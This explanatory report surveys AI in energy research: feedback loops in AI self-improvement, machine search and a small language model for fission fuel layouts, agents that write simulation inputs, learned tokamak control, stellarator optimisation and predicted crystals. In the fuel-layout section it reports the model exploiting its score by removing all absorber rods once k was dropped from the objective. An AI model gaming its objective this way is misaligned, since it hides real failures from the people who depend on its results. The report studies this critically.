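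Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stayed fixed. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more effort finds better algorithms. The loop accelerates if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better algorithms) > 1,

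which is equivalent to a positive m in the simpler model.

For the return to research, they compare growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. For the gain in capability, they use the Epoch index, on which a doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points, or 6.5 when expressed in natural logarithms. The loop therefore accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by more than

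1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

ln(4) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below that threshold.

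However, the conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. In one of the estimates the paper lists, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise the return to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. Research effort may also be growing faster than the paper assumes. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would lower the return and raise the threshold again. In a July note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

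Newer survey figures don't settle the question. To reach the 15% threshold over 16 points, research would have to become nearly twelve times as productive. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated their own productivity gain at about 12 times. But METR considered those answers very weak evidence, and a newer model probably scores more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would reduce the gain per point.

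Several things could stop an acceleration soon after it began. Experiments need chips, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training outside the final runs. If faster researchers need proportionally more experiments, the supply of chips will limit them. Some improvements can also only go so far, since a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. However, better models bring in revenue that buys more chips, so AI progress could accelerate even if the software loop is too weak to cause this alone.

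Even a strong feedback loop might improve only some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in tasks that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. They suggest that breakthroughs in computational chemistry could lead to new materials while progress stays slow in messier fields. Anthropic similarly argues that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. The same limit applies to steel that has to last for decades inside a reactor.

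## Designing the core of a fission reactor

Designers compare reactor cores in simulation and build very few, because nobody can build thousands of them to find out which is best. Core design therefore suits machine search fairly well. Researchers have been trying search programs on it since at least the 1990s, and have recently begun to use language models too.

### What the designer chooses

A fission reactor gets its heat from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, usually uranium-235. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron may split and release two or three more, which can split other nuclei. Some neutrons escape from the core, and other materials absorb some of the rest. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation. The reaction runs steadily when k is 1, dies away below 1 and grows above it.

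A fission chain reaction can grow very fast. In a water-cooled reactor, each generation of neutrons lasts roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. If every neutron appeared the moment a nucleus split, a k of 1.001, meaning each generation is 0.1% larger than the last, would multiply the power by 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000, in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 appear seconds later, when fragments of the split nuclei decay. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than 0.0065, the reaction depends on these late neutrons, and operators have time to control it.

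A core that started with a k of exactly 1 would soon stop as it used up its fuel. Designers therefore load extra fuel and cancel the surplus with materials that absorb neutrons. Some of these materials are in control rods, which operators can move in and out of the core. Burnable absorbers, such as gadolinium mixed into some of the fuel, need no operator because they absorb many neutrons at first and fewer as the fuel is used up.

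The designer decides how much uranium-235 the fuel contains, where to put the absorbers, how wide to make the coolant channels, and how to shape and space the parts. These choices affect one another. A wider channel carries away more heat but leaves less room for fuel. If the coolant is water, a wider channel also changes k, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily.

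The hottest spot limits the power of the whole core, since the fuel or its metal casing will fail there first. Suppose the fuel at that spot produces 1.5 times the average power and is already at its limit. A design that lowers the ratio to 1.4 could let the core run at about 7% higher power (1.5 ÷ 1.4) without exceeding the limit. The fuel must also last long enough between shutdowns to be worth its cost, so a design that performs very well on the first day may still be a poor choice if it performs badly two years later.

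### Search with a substitute for the simulation

The usual search loop resembles AlphaEvolve's, with a physics simulation as the evaluator. Many reactor studies use a genetic algorithm, which combines parts of two good designs and adds a few random changes.

The simulation is the slow part. One common method, called Monte Carlo, follows neutrons through the core one at a time and uses random numbers to decide whether each is absorbed, bounces off a nucleus or splits it. The random error in the result shrinks as the program follows more neutrons. A separate simulation calculates how the coolant flows and how hot each part of the core gets. A surrogate model saves time by learning to approximate these results from a limited number of full simulations.

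In 2021 a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee used a surrogate to shape the cooling channels of a small core, one metre across and 80 cm tall. The core was a simplified version of one planned for the Transformational Challenge Reactor, which was to have 3D-printed parts. A printed channel can widen and narrow along its length, so the program could set the width at nine heights in each of nine rings of fuel, 81 widths in all. The team wanted to even out the temperature within each 10 cm slice of the core while keeping the chain reaction going.

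A full simulation of the flow and temperature took about two hours on 16 processors, while the surrogate took about 150 seconds on one graphics chip. The team tested roughly 10,000 shapes with the surrogate and about 100 with the full physics. Running the flow simulation on all 10,000 shapes, one after another, would have taken more than two years.

The surrogate combined simplified physics with a statistical formula that predicts the score of a new design, p, from designs p₁, p₂ and so on that already have scores:

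predicted score = c₁K(p, p₁) + c₂K(p, p₂) + …, where K = e^(−d²/2).

Here d measures how much two designs differ, and the program sets the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on to match the known scores. K is 0.61 for a design at distance 1 but 0.01 at distance 3, so the scored designs contribute little to the formula's estimate for a new design that is unlike any of them.

A search is likely to end up in such places, because the surrogate's errors there can make a poor design look like the best one. The Oak Ridge team dealt with this by running the full simulation on the most promising designs, adding the results to the surrogate's data and searching again, for four rounds in all. The surrogate was still only about 95% accurate. The best design's score was about 291 °C, so a 5% error is about 15 °C, and the surrogate can't reliably rank designs whose scores differ by less than that.

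The team's measure of uneven temperature fell from 842 °C with channels of constant width to 291 °C with the new design. That comparison leaves out other ways engineers can even out temperatures, such as varying the fuel from place to place. The team wanted smaller temperature differences because they should reduce mechanical stress, but this first study didn't calculate any stresses. The result therefore belongs in the lowest of the four grades of invention, a better score in simulation.

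The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transformational Challenge Reactor (TCR)* describes a plan to 3D-print a small reactor, fuel it and test it. POWER magazine's *Nuclear Reactor with 3D-Printed Core Slated for Operation in 2023* reported that the project was on track. The reactor was apparently never built. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Transformational Challenge Reactor Program* reports that the programme is joining two others that work on manufacturing and materials. The laboratory now describes the programme's goal in the past tense and emphasises the technology passed to industry.

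### A language model that arranges fuel rods

The Oak Ridge program adjusted 81 numbers but could not change what they described. *ReactorFold* (Lee, 2025) claimed that a small language model had gone beyond the design choices covered by its training data. Yoonpyo Lee published this first version in December 2025 and has since revised it heavily with three co-authors. The revised version has better experiments and supports a more modest conclusion.

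The task was to arrange the rods in one fuel assembly, a square bundle of 17 × 17 = 289 positions. Tubes for control rods and instruments take up 25 of them. The other 264 hold fuel rods, some of which also contain gadolinium. Even if exactly 16 rods contain gadolinium, there are about 1.7 × 10²⁵ ways to place them, far too many to simulate.

Lee wrote each layout as a string of letters, one for each position, so that a language model could learn to produce it. The model was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, tiny by current standards. It first trained on 10,000 simulated layouts, all with 16 gadolinium rods. In a second stage, it proposed new layouts in pairs, a Monte Carlo simulation scored both, and training made the model more likely to produce the better one. Each run used 2,000 simulations in this stage.

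The score, where lower is better, was

0.6F_q + 0.4F_ΔH + 100|k − 1.05|.

F_q is the power at the hottest point divided by the average. F_ΔH is the total power of the most powerful rod divided by that of an average rod. A rod's total power determines how much the coolant beside it heats up. Both ratios would be 1 if power were perfectly even. The last term penalises a k that misses 1.05, a target that leaves a surplus for fresh fuel to use up. A perfect layout would score 1.

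Take an invented layout with F_q = 1.80, F_ΔH = 1.25 and k = 1.052. Its score is

0.6 × 1.80 + 0.4 × 1.25 + 100 × 0.002 = 1.08 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.78.

If k were 1.16 instead, the last term alone would be 11. A layout with 16 gadolinium rods has a k of about 1.16, because so few rods can't absorb enough neutrons. No arrangement of 16 rods can make up for this by evening out the power, so adding rods greatly improves the score. After training, the language model's best layouts had 28 to 35 rods.

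Lee and the co-authors compared the language model with three simpler searches, each with the same 2,000 simulations per run. The scores are averages of the best layout from each of five runs:

| Search method | What it started with | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Training on 16-rod layouts | 1.65 |
| Genetic algorithm | Layouts with 10 to 30 gadolinium rods | 1.90 |
| Random search | No hint about the number of rods | 1.77 |
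| Random search | Told to use 20 to 40 rods | 1.65 |

In the last row, a program given the approximate number of gadolinium rods places them at random 2,000 times and keeps the best layout. It does as well as the language model, so the comparison gives no evidence that the model finds better arrangements.

The genetic algorithm was a weak baseline, since it did worse than even random search without a hint. Only about 3% of the random search's layouts had between 28 and 35 rods. The genetic algorithm's best layouts had 29 to 31, so it did worse despite finding a suitable number of rods.

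In the language model's favour, it found the right range for the number of gadolinium rods from the scores, while the better random search was given that range. But an engineer could find it with two simulations. The symmetrical reference layouts with 16 and 24 rods have k values of 1.1675 and 1.0861, a drop of about 0.01 per rod, and a straight line through those two points reaches 1.05 at between 27 and 28 rods. The language model was also trained on 10,000 simulated layouts, five times as many as the random search ever used.

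The trained model produces good layouts more often than random search. Lee and colleagues drew 500 of its layouts without selecting the best, and 20% had a k within 0.005 of the target, compared with 5% for random search between 20 and 40 rods. Among layouts with 28 to 35 rods, the success rate was 29% for the model and 14% for random search. The model may have learned something about placement, or it may favour the best numbers of rods within that range. A higher success rate could be valuable if each simulation were much slower, but here one took about 13 seconds on a desktop computer.

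These figures also depend on a program that repairs the model's output. Of 10,000 raw answers, none was a valid lattice with exactly 289 positions. Most were too long, so the program cut them to length. In 92% of cases, it also had to put control or instrument tubes back in their fixed places.

### How the claims changed

In the first version, Lee let the language model change the number of gadolinium rods but held the genetic algorithm to 16. The genetic algorithm scored 9.32, and Lee reported a sixfold improvement over it. That version penalised only a k outside the range 1.02 to 1.08. The genetic algorithm's best k was about 1.157, so the penalty was

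100 × (1.157 − 1.08) = 7.7,

or more than four fifths of its score. The sixfold improvement therefore came mostly from a rule that applied to only one of the two methods.

Lee nevertheless argued that the model had shown "emergent design-space expansion" and "genuine internalization of reactor physics". The revised version lets the genetic algorithm vary the number of rods and adds the random searches. Its new title, *Scientific feedback reveals productive regimes beyond training conventions*, claims much less. Feedback from a simulation did move the model away from its training examples.

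Two further tests in the revision count against the idea that the model understands the physics. When the researchers dropped k from the score, the model removed all the gadolinium in four of five runs, which made the power more even but left far too large a surplus. The model was optimizing whatever the score measured. The researchers also asked ten trained versions of the model for layouts with k values from 1.02 to 1.08. A higher k calls for fewer absorber rods, but only one of the ten clearly changed the number of rods in response. This test was small, since it used single models from earlier runs.

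The first version also suggested that irregular layouts could outperform the symmetrical ones engineers prefer, but the evidence for this is weak. In the revision, the symmetrical layout with 16 gadolinium rods has a power score (the first two terms alone) of about 1.52, better than the language model's 1.61. But that symmetrical layout misses the target k by a wide margin, and power may be easier to even out with fewer absorbers, so the comparison doesn't settle which kind of layout is better.

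### What the flat model leaves out

Even a perfect score would leave most of the design work undone. The simulation is two-dimensional, so it treats the rods as identical from top to bottom. It covers a single assembly and reflects neutrons at the edges, as though mirror images of that assembly continued forever, so no neutrons leak out and no neighbouring assembly has older or different fuel. It also assumes fresh fuel, fully withdrawn control rods and water of uniform density, although in a real core hotter water is less dense and slows fewer neutrons.

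Lee and colleagues checked how the fuel would age in five layouts: one from each of two versions of their training method, one from the genetic algorithm and two symmetrical references. In every case, k fell to 1 after the fuel had released about 27 megawatt-days of heat per kilogram, which would take roughly 770 days at the assumed power. The optimised layouts therefore started with a more suitable k but did not make the fuel last longer.

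Random error in the simulation also affected the scores. The researchers took the ten best layouts from the two versions of their method and simulated them again, following 20 million neutrons instead of 400,000. The average penalty for missing the target k rose from about 0.04 to 0.12, because layouts chosen for their scores in a noisy simulation owe some of their success to luck. The total score still improved for eight of the ten, because the first simulations had overstated F_q, which random error tends to push up since it is the highest of many noisy readings.

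### Agents that prepare the simulations

Most language-model agents in reactor engineering help with simulations rather than invent cores. According to *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026), agents can now write the input files for reactor and radiation-shielding simulations, run the simulations and process the results. Each simulation program has its own input language for describing shapes, materials and the quantities to record, and engineers can take longer to write an input file than the computer takes to do the calculation.

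Until recently, language models were poor at designing reactor cores. In May 2025, Oak Ridge gave 14 teams of specialists a day to try ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and other models on fission and fusion problems. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy* (Almeldein, Alnaggar et al., 2025) reports that the models were useful for summarising literature and planning work, but that no team obtained code ready for real use. Teams working with restricted nuclear programs such as SCALE and MCNP couldn't get working input files. A one-day trial of older models is weak evidence of what is possible now, but restricted software is still a problem because a model can't learn an input language that hardly appears in its training data.

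In a newer test, *PHITSBench*, Ji and Boriskina (2026) measured how much the right documents help. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a set of 282 tasks for PHITS, a Monte Carlo program that engineers use for shielding, detectors and medical physics. They ran each finished file and compared its results with a reference, so a file that ran but gave wrong physics would fail. Without special help, the model succeeded on 95% of tasks that involved changing a working file, 70% of those that involved repairing a broken one, and none of those that involved writing one from a description alone.

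The share of new files the model wrote correctly rose to 57% when it was given the PHITS manual and a catalogue of the program's rules. A language model had drafted the catalogue from the program's source code, and an expert had corrected and extended it. Letting the model work as an agent raised the share to between 66% and 73%.

Most of the remaining errors came from choosing or setting up the wrong quantity to measure. These are worse than syntax errors because PHITS may run the file without reporting a problem and produce meaningless numbers. The tasks come from the program's library of examples and exclude overly complex shapes, so a full reactor core could well be harder.

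*AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for SAM, a program from Argonne National Laboratory that is closer to reactor design. SAM calculates how coolant and heat move through a whole reactor system, and an analyst can take days or weeks to prepare one model. The agent reads reports, spreadsheets and diagrams, puts the information into a file that a person can check, and then writes the SAM input.

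It produced a file that ran in all four test cases, which included the core of a proposed sodium-cooled reactor and the main loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment. In the two cases that involved PDF reports, it found 45 of the 51 items it needed. It found all 37 items it had to read or work out from diagrams.

This work is useful, but the evaluation was lenient. People, rather than the agent, ran the simulations, and Abulawi and colleagues judged the results largely by whether they followed expected trends, such as the salt being hottest near the core's outlet. They didn't compare the agent with human analysts, who also make mistakes. The agent labels the values it has to assume. This is essential in safety work, because a program can run on a plausible assumed value and still give a false safety margin. Abulawi and colleagues insist on manual review for this reason.

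Setting up a simulation of a given design is also a different task from improving the design. *NeutronGym* (2026) tests both, though for instruments that study materials with neutron beams, not for reactors. The best language model passed 7 of 16 tasks that required rebuilding a published instrument from its specification. On two tasks that required a better design, no model reached the target of 80% of the improvement that a conventional search had achieved. The test is too small to rank the models, but its results are consistent with those from the fuel assembly, where random search with a sensible hint did as well as a language model.

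No operating reactor appears to have a core designed mainly by AI. Researchers have long used genetic algorithms and similar programs, which some people count as AI, to study where to put fuel assemblies at each refuelling. But they typically rearrange fuel that engineers have already designed, within safety limits that engineers have set. The Transformational Challenge Reactor might have come closer, because a search program shaped its cooling channels, but people had chosen its fuel, coolant and overall layout before the search began.

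## Controlling and designing fusion devices

Designers of fission reactors can start from working reactors, but nobody has yet built a fusion power plant. Fusion researchers have used AI to control experimental machines and to search for better designs. The evidence for control is stronger because researchers have tested it on real plasma.

### What a fusion device has to do

The easiest fusion reaction merges two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into a helium nucleus and a neutron. The nuclei repel each other, so they merge in useful numbers only at around 100 million °C or more. At that temperature, the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The helium nucleus, or alpha particle, carries a fifth of the energy released. Because it is charged, a magnetic field can hold it in the plasma, where it helps keep the fuel hot. The neutron has no charge, so the field can't hold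 it, and it carries the other four fifths of the energy into the wall.

A plasma can keep itself hot if it is dense enough, hot enough and loses heat slowly enough. A common rule of thumb is

density × temperature × confinement time ≥ 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³.

Confinement time is roughly how long the plasma would keep its heat if nothing replaced it, and 1 keV is about 11.6 million °C. A plasma with 3 × 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV (about 174 million °C) would need a confinement time of

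3 × 10²¹ ÷ (3 × 10²⁰ × 15) ≈ 0.67 seconds.

Net fusion energy is an easier target because it requires only that the fuel release more energy than the heating system delivers to it. In August, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that only one machine had achieved this, the National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a tiny fuel capsule. Those lasers draw far more energy as electricity than they deliver to the capsule. No machine that confines plasma with magnets has achieved net fusion energy.

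Most magnetic fusion machines are tokamaks, doughnut-shaped chambers in which magnets and a large electric current through the plasma together produce the confining field. If the plasma becomes unstable, the current can collapse suddenly and damage the wall. Physicists call this a disruption. A stellarator gets its twisted field from the shape of its magnets and needs no large current, so it avoids such disruptions. But the shape is very complicated, and engineers have to get it right before they build anything.

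Cadena, Merlo and colleagues (2025), researchers at the stellarator company Proxima Fusion, note in *ConStellaration* that pressure can make a stellarator's plasma unstable. The company's head, Francesco Sciortino, therefore overstates the case when he says, "We don't have instabilities in the first place," in ImpactAlpha's *Race to commercialize fusion power goes thermonuclear*.

### A learned controller for TCV

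A tall, narrow plasma holds heat better than a round one, but it tends to drift up or down until it hits the wall. Tokamak engineers usually prevent this by calculating the magnet currents in advance and adding several controllers that each regulate one quantity, such as the plasma's height. They must redo much of this work for every new shape.

In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with a single neural network. The team came from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, which runs the TCV tokamak, a research machine 1.5 metres high. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and gradually comes to favour the actions that score well. Here the actions were voltages on TCV's 19 magnetic coils, and the score measured how closely a simulated plasma matched the current,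 position and shape the physicists specified.

Training took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running in parallel. A second, larger network estimated future scores during training but never ran on the tokamak. The controller had only about 266,000 weights, because it had to read 92 measurements and compute new voltages within 50 microseconds, 10,000 times a second.

A controller trained this way could easily have learned to exploit the simulator's errors. The team varied the plasma's pressure and electrical resistance between simulations, so the network couldn't rely on exact values. They also penalised it for entering conditions that the simulator represented poorly. The method depended on people who knew the machine's faults. For example, TCV's power supplies sometimes stuck at zero current, so the team trained the network to avoid lingering there.

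The network then ran on TCV without further adjustment. A conventional controller started each plasma and then handed over control. In the basic test, which lasted about a second, the typical error was 0.62 kiloamps in a current of up to 150 kiloamps, and 0.75 cm in the position of the plasma's boundary. The team had aimed for errors within 5 kiloamps and 2 cm. The boundary's position is only known to about a centimetre, but the result still seems more than good enough.

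The network also controlled much harder shapes. In one, an uncorrected vertical drift would have grown about 2.7-fold every 0.7 milliseconds, and the network could make only seven corrections in that time. In another, it kept two separate droplets of plasma in the chamber for 0.2 seconds. Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have done this too, with much more engineering. The main gain was that trying a new shape took less work. The experiments did not bring TCV any closer to net energy, and the simulator didn't model how heat moves through the plasma.

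### Avoiding instability on DIII-D

A plasma held in shape can still become unstable inside. In a tearing instability, the nested magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, so heat escapes and a disruption often follows. Physics simulations of tearing are too slow to guide a machine while it runs.

Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, used a learned predictor instead. From measurements of the plasma, it estimated the pressure and the chance of tearing, or "tearability", 25 milliseconds ahead. This predictor served as the training environment for a controller, whose score was

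- β_N, if T < k;
- k − T, otherwise.

Here β_N is the pressure relative to a standard limit, T is the tearability and k is a threshold the researchers choose. Suppose k is 0.5 and β_N is 2. A tearability of 0.49 gives a score of 2, but 0.51 gives −0.01. The controller therefore learns to raise the pressure until the tearability is just below the threshold.

The team tested it on DIII-D in San Diego, the largest magnetic fusion machine in the United States. The controller set the total power of the heating beams and how D-shaped the plasma was. The main comparison involved five runs:

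| Control | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | β_N of 1.7 | Stable |
| Conventional | β_N of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Learned | k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s |
| Learned | k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned | k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end |

Only the most cautious learned controller failed. It tried to cut the beam power when the predictor predicted trouble, but the power was already at the minimum the engineers had set, a limit that its training had not included.

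Seo and colleagues also report that tearability stayed just below the threshold in the k = 0.5 run, but this is weak evidence because the figure comes from the same predictor used to train the controller. The plasma also survived and sustained more pressure over time than the stable conventional run, which is more convincing. Still, a handful of runs can't show how often the method would prevent a disruption, and the team calls it a proof of concept. A power plant would need a very low failure rate, since even a few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France.

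### From TCV to SPARC

Later work has covered other parts of a tokamak's operation. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used a learned model to plan how to shut the plasma down safely, then tested the plans on the TCV tokamak. Their team included a researcher from Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and hopes it will be the first magnetic fusion machine to produce net energy.

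Google DeepMind announced a partnership with CFS in October 2025. Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) reports that CFS would use TORAX, DeepMind's open-source plasma simulator, to look for efficient ways to run SPARC before switching it on fully in late 2026 or early 2027. The companies also planned to build on the TCV experiments by testing whether DeepMind's software could help operate SPARC.

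CFS is also working with the chipmaker Nvidia and the engineering company Siemens on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of SPARC to run alongside the real machine. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in a press release that this would compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization" (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). *NVIDIA и DeepMind взялись за термояд. ИИ будет предсказывать плазму между запусками* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the twin is supposed to learn from each of SPARC's pulses. Simulation may well save time on a machine where every pulse is expensive, but SPARC hasn't produced any pulses yet, so Mumgaard's claim about how much is still a forecast.

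### Why stellarators suit computer search

A stellarator's designer first chooses the shape of the plasma's outer surface. From that shape, a program can calculate the magnetic field inside and estimate how well the field would hold the plasma. A list of numbers describes the surface, so a search program can change the numbers and score each new shape without anyone building a magnet.

Let R be the distance from the central axis, Z the height, φ the angle around the doughnut and θ the angle around its cross-section. A simple twisted surface is

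R = 10 + cos θ + 0.3 cos(θ − 3φ)
Z = sin θ − 0.3 sin(θ − 3φ).

The terms containing 0.3 change the cross-section from a circle to an ellipse that rotates as φ increases. At φ = 0 it is 2.6 units wide and 1.4 tall, and at φ = 60° it is 1.4 wide and 2.6 tall. Practical designs use many more terms, and most combinations give a poor field or no valid field.

The ConStellaration dataset from Proxima Fusion contains about 158,000 surfaces, each described by up to 80 numbers of this kind, along with the calculated fields and measures of their quality. All the fields are at least roughly "quasi-isodynamic". In a field with this property, particles trapped in weak parts of the field don't steadily drift outwards, and the plasma carries almost no net current.

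Cadena and colleagues also set three design problems, each with a score to beat:

| Problem | Goal | Main constraints | Starting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The least stretched cross-section | Compactness, a D-shape and enough twist in the field | 0.969 |
| Simple-to-build | A field that simpler coils could produce | Compactness, twist and a nearly quasi-isodynamic field | 0.431 |
| Stable | The best trade-offs between simple coils and compactness | Twist, a nearly quasi-isodynamic field, and estimates of stability and turbulence | 130.0 |

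Scores on the first two problems run from 0 to 1, and a shape that breaks a constraint by more than a small tolerance gets 0. The third score measures the quality of the trade-offs across a set of designs, so it can exceed 1. Valid shapes are rare. Only 41 shapes in the dataset satisfied even a relaxed version of the geometric problem, and two of the three standard search methods the team tried found no valid answer to either of the first two problems.

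### The best designs so far

On the geometric problem, a University of Bonn group took first place on the public leaderboard in May 2026 (Weißberg, Heep and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Stellarator Geometry Optimisation for Nuclear Fusion*). The group started from the five best existing entries, improved each with small adjustments, and then searched among blends of the improved shapes. They submitted a shape that scored 0.9743, and their best reached 0.9763. If a perfect score means a cross-section that isn't stretched at all, the best shape's greatest length-to-width ratio is about 1.21, compared with 1.27 for Proxima's solution.

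This is a small gain on the easiest problem, and others have since posted better scores on the leaderboard. Three of the problem's four measures are pure geometry and don't require calculating the magnetic field. The group didn't try the other two problems. It used fairly conventional mathematics, with no language model, so the result is little evidence of whether newer AI gives better designs.

A good score on this benchmark is also not enough to show that a design would suit a power plant. Landreman, Czekanski and colleagues (*Bayesian optimization of stellarator alpha-particle confinement*, 2026) searched directly for shapes that confine alpha particles. Their program followed 25,000 simulated particles through each candidate and stopped early if too many escaped. They used a surrogate model based on the results to choose which shape to try next.

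The search produced five designs, three of which lost less than 0.06% of the alpha particles' energy. The other two lost up to 1%, but they also had to pass a stability test, which made the search much harder. When the team ran the same calculation on ConStellaration shapes from its own data, every one lost more than 15%. In a plant with 2,000 megawatts of fusion power, alpha particles would carry 400 megawatts, so a 15% loss would send 60 megawatts into the wall and a 1% loss would send 4 megawatts.

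The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had optimised the ConStellaration shapes for this quantity. But all five new designs depart clearly from the ideal quasi-isodynamic pattern, which suggests that the usual target rules out some good machines. The ConStellaration data were still useful, because when Landreman and colleagues removed the ConStellaration shapes and similar ones from the data that defined their search, none of the new stable designs confined alpha particles as well.

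Generative models can propose stellarator shapes quickly, but those shapes may lose useful features when they are refined. *Data-Driven Generation of Compact Quasi-Isodynamic Stellarators* (2026) describes a very compact design whose major radius was about 4 times its minor radius. A second search improved the magnetic field but was not constrained to keep the design compact, and the ratio rose to more than 10.

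Designing the coils is a separate problem. *A proof-of-concept for automated AI-driven stellarator coil optimization with in-the-loop finite-element calculations* (2026) describes a program that designs them continuously, with either a genetic algorithm or a language model choosing the next batch of runs. Its developers haven't yet tested it on a large range of plasma shapes.

Nobody appears to be building a shape from the ConStellaration leaderboard, but computer-optimised stellarators do work. Experiments on Germany's Wendelstein 7-X, which was designed long before today's AI, have confirmed that a roughly quasi-isodynamic field reduces heat loss. Proxima Fusion (2025) published a power-plant concept called Stellaris that builds on those results. By September 2025 the company had raised €200 million and said it was moving into hardware, but Stellaris is still only a design.

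### Walls, fuel and cost

Better control could prevent some disruptions, better shapes could keep more heat in the plasma, and faster simulations let researchers try more ideas before using an expensive machine. These methods do much less about the neutrons, which damage the wall even when the plasma is well controlled. A search can reduce the number of alpha particles that hit the wall, but it can't make the wall material last longer.

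Another problem is the supply of tritium, which is radioactive and extremely scarce in nature. A plant producing 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would use about 56 kilograms in a year of continuous running. It would have to make its own by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" containing lithium, which turns into tritium when it absorbs neutrons. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, and some neutrons will miss the lithium, so the blanket also needs a material that multiplies neutrons. Shape searches can help a little by finding fields that work with coils further from the plasma, which leaves more room for the blanket. But no fusion machine has yet bred enough tritium to replace what it burns.

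A design with sound physics can still be too expensive to build. Wendelstein 7-X needed coils accurate to millimetres, and the United States cancelled another optimised stellarator, NCSX, after complicated parts led to delays and overspending. The simple-to-build problem addresses this by estimating how easy the coils would be to make, but its score doesn't include a price. Tokamaks are expensive too. CFS had raised almost $3 billion by January 2026, and Proctor (2026) reports in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* that investors added another billion in July, before SPARC had produced any net energy.

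## Materials for energy: from predicted compound to tested sample

A fusion plant needs wall materials that can survive its neutrons, and better batteries and solar cells also depend on better materials. To find a new material, researchers propose a compound, predict whether it is stable and useful, make it, check what they have made, and test it in a device. AI has made the first two steps much faster, but people found problems with the best-known projects when they examined what the laboratory had made.

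### Energy above the hull

A proposed crystal is only worth making if its atoms won't rearrange into something else. Researchers judge this by comparing energies. They usually calculate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), which approximates how the electrons in a material behave.

Suppose elements A and B form a known compound, AB, with an energy of −400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, where the pure elements count as 0. Someone proposes a new compound, A₃B. Its four atoms could instead form AB and leave two atoms of pure A, for an average of

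(2 × −400 + 2 × 0) ÷ 4 = −200 meV per atom.

If DFT calculates the energy of A₃B as −230 meV, the compound is 30 meV below that mixture and should be stable. At −180 meV, it would be 20 meV above the mixture and would tend to break up. On a graph of energy against composition, the lines joining the stable compounds form the convex hull. A compound's energy above the hull is how much its energy exceeds that of the lowest-energy competing mixture.

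Finding a new competing compound can change a material's calculated stability. If A₂B turns out to have an energy of −320 meV per atom, the four atoms of A₃B could instead form A₂B and one leftover atom of A, with an average energy of −240. A₃B, at −230, would then be 10 meV per atom above the hull.

Errors in the calculations also matter, because many margins are this small. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) compared three large databases. Of 31 compounds that appear in more than one database, 14 are below the hull in one and above it in another.

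The hull also leaves out the effect of temperature. The databases describe ordered crystals, in which each element has its own sites. In a hot furnace, two elements often share sites at random, because there are far more random arrangements than ordered ones. If they share the sites equally at 1,000 °C, the randomness lowers the free energy by up to about 76 meV for each atom on those sites (the thermal energy, 110 meV, times ln 2). That can outweigh the ordered crystal's lower energy, so the furnace produces a disordered crystal that chemists may already know.

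### Millions of predicted crystals

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced "the discovery of 2.2 million new crystals" (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*). These crystals were predictions from a system called GNoME. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. One branch of the search generated more than a billion candidates by altering known crystals, mostly by swapping some elements for others. A neural network estimated the candidates' energies, density functional theory (DFT) calculations checked the most promising, and the results became training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of checked candidates that were stable according to DFT rose from under 6% to over 80%.

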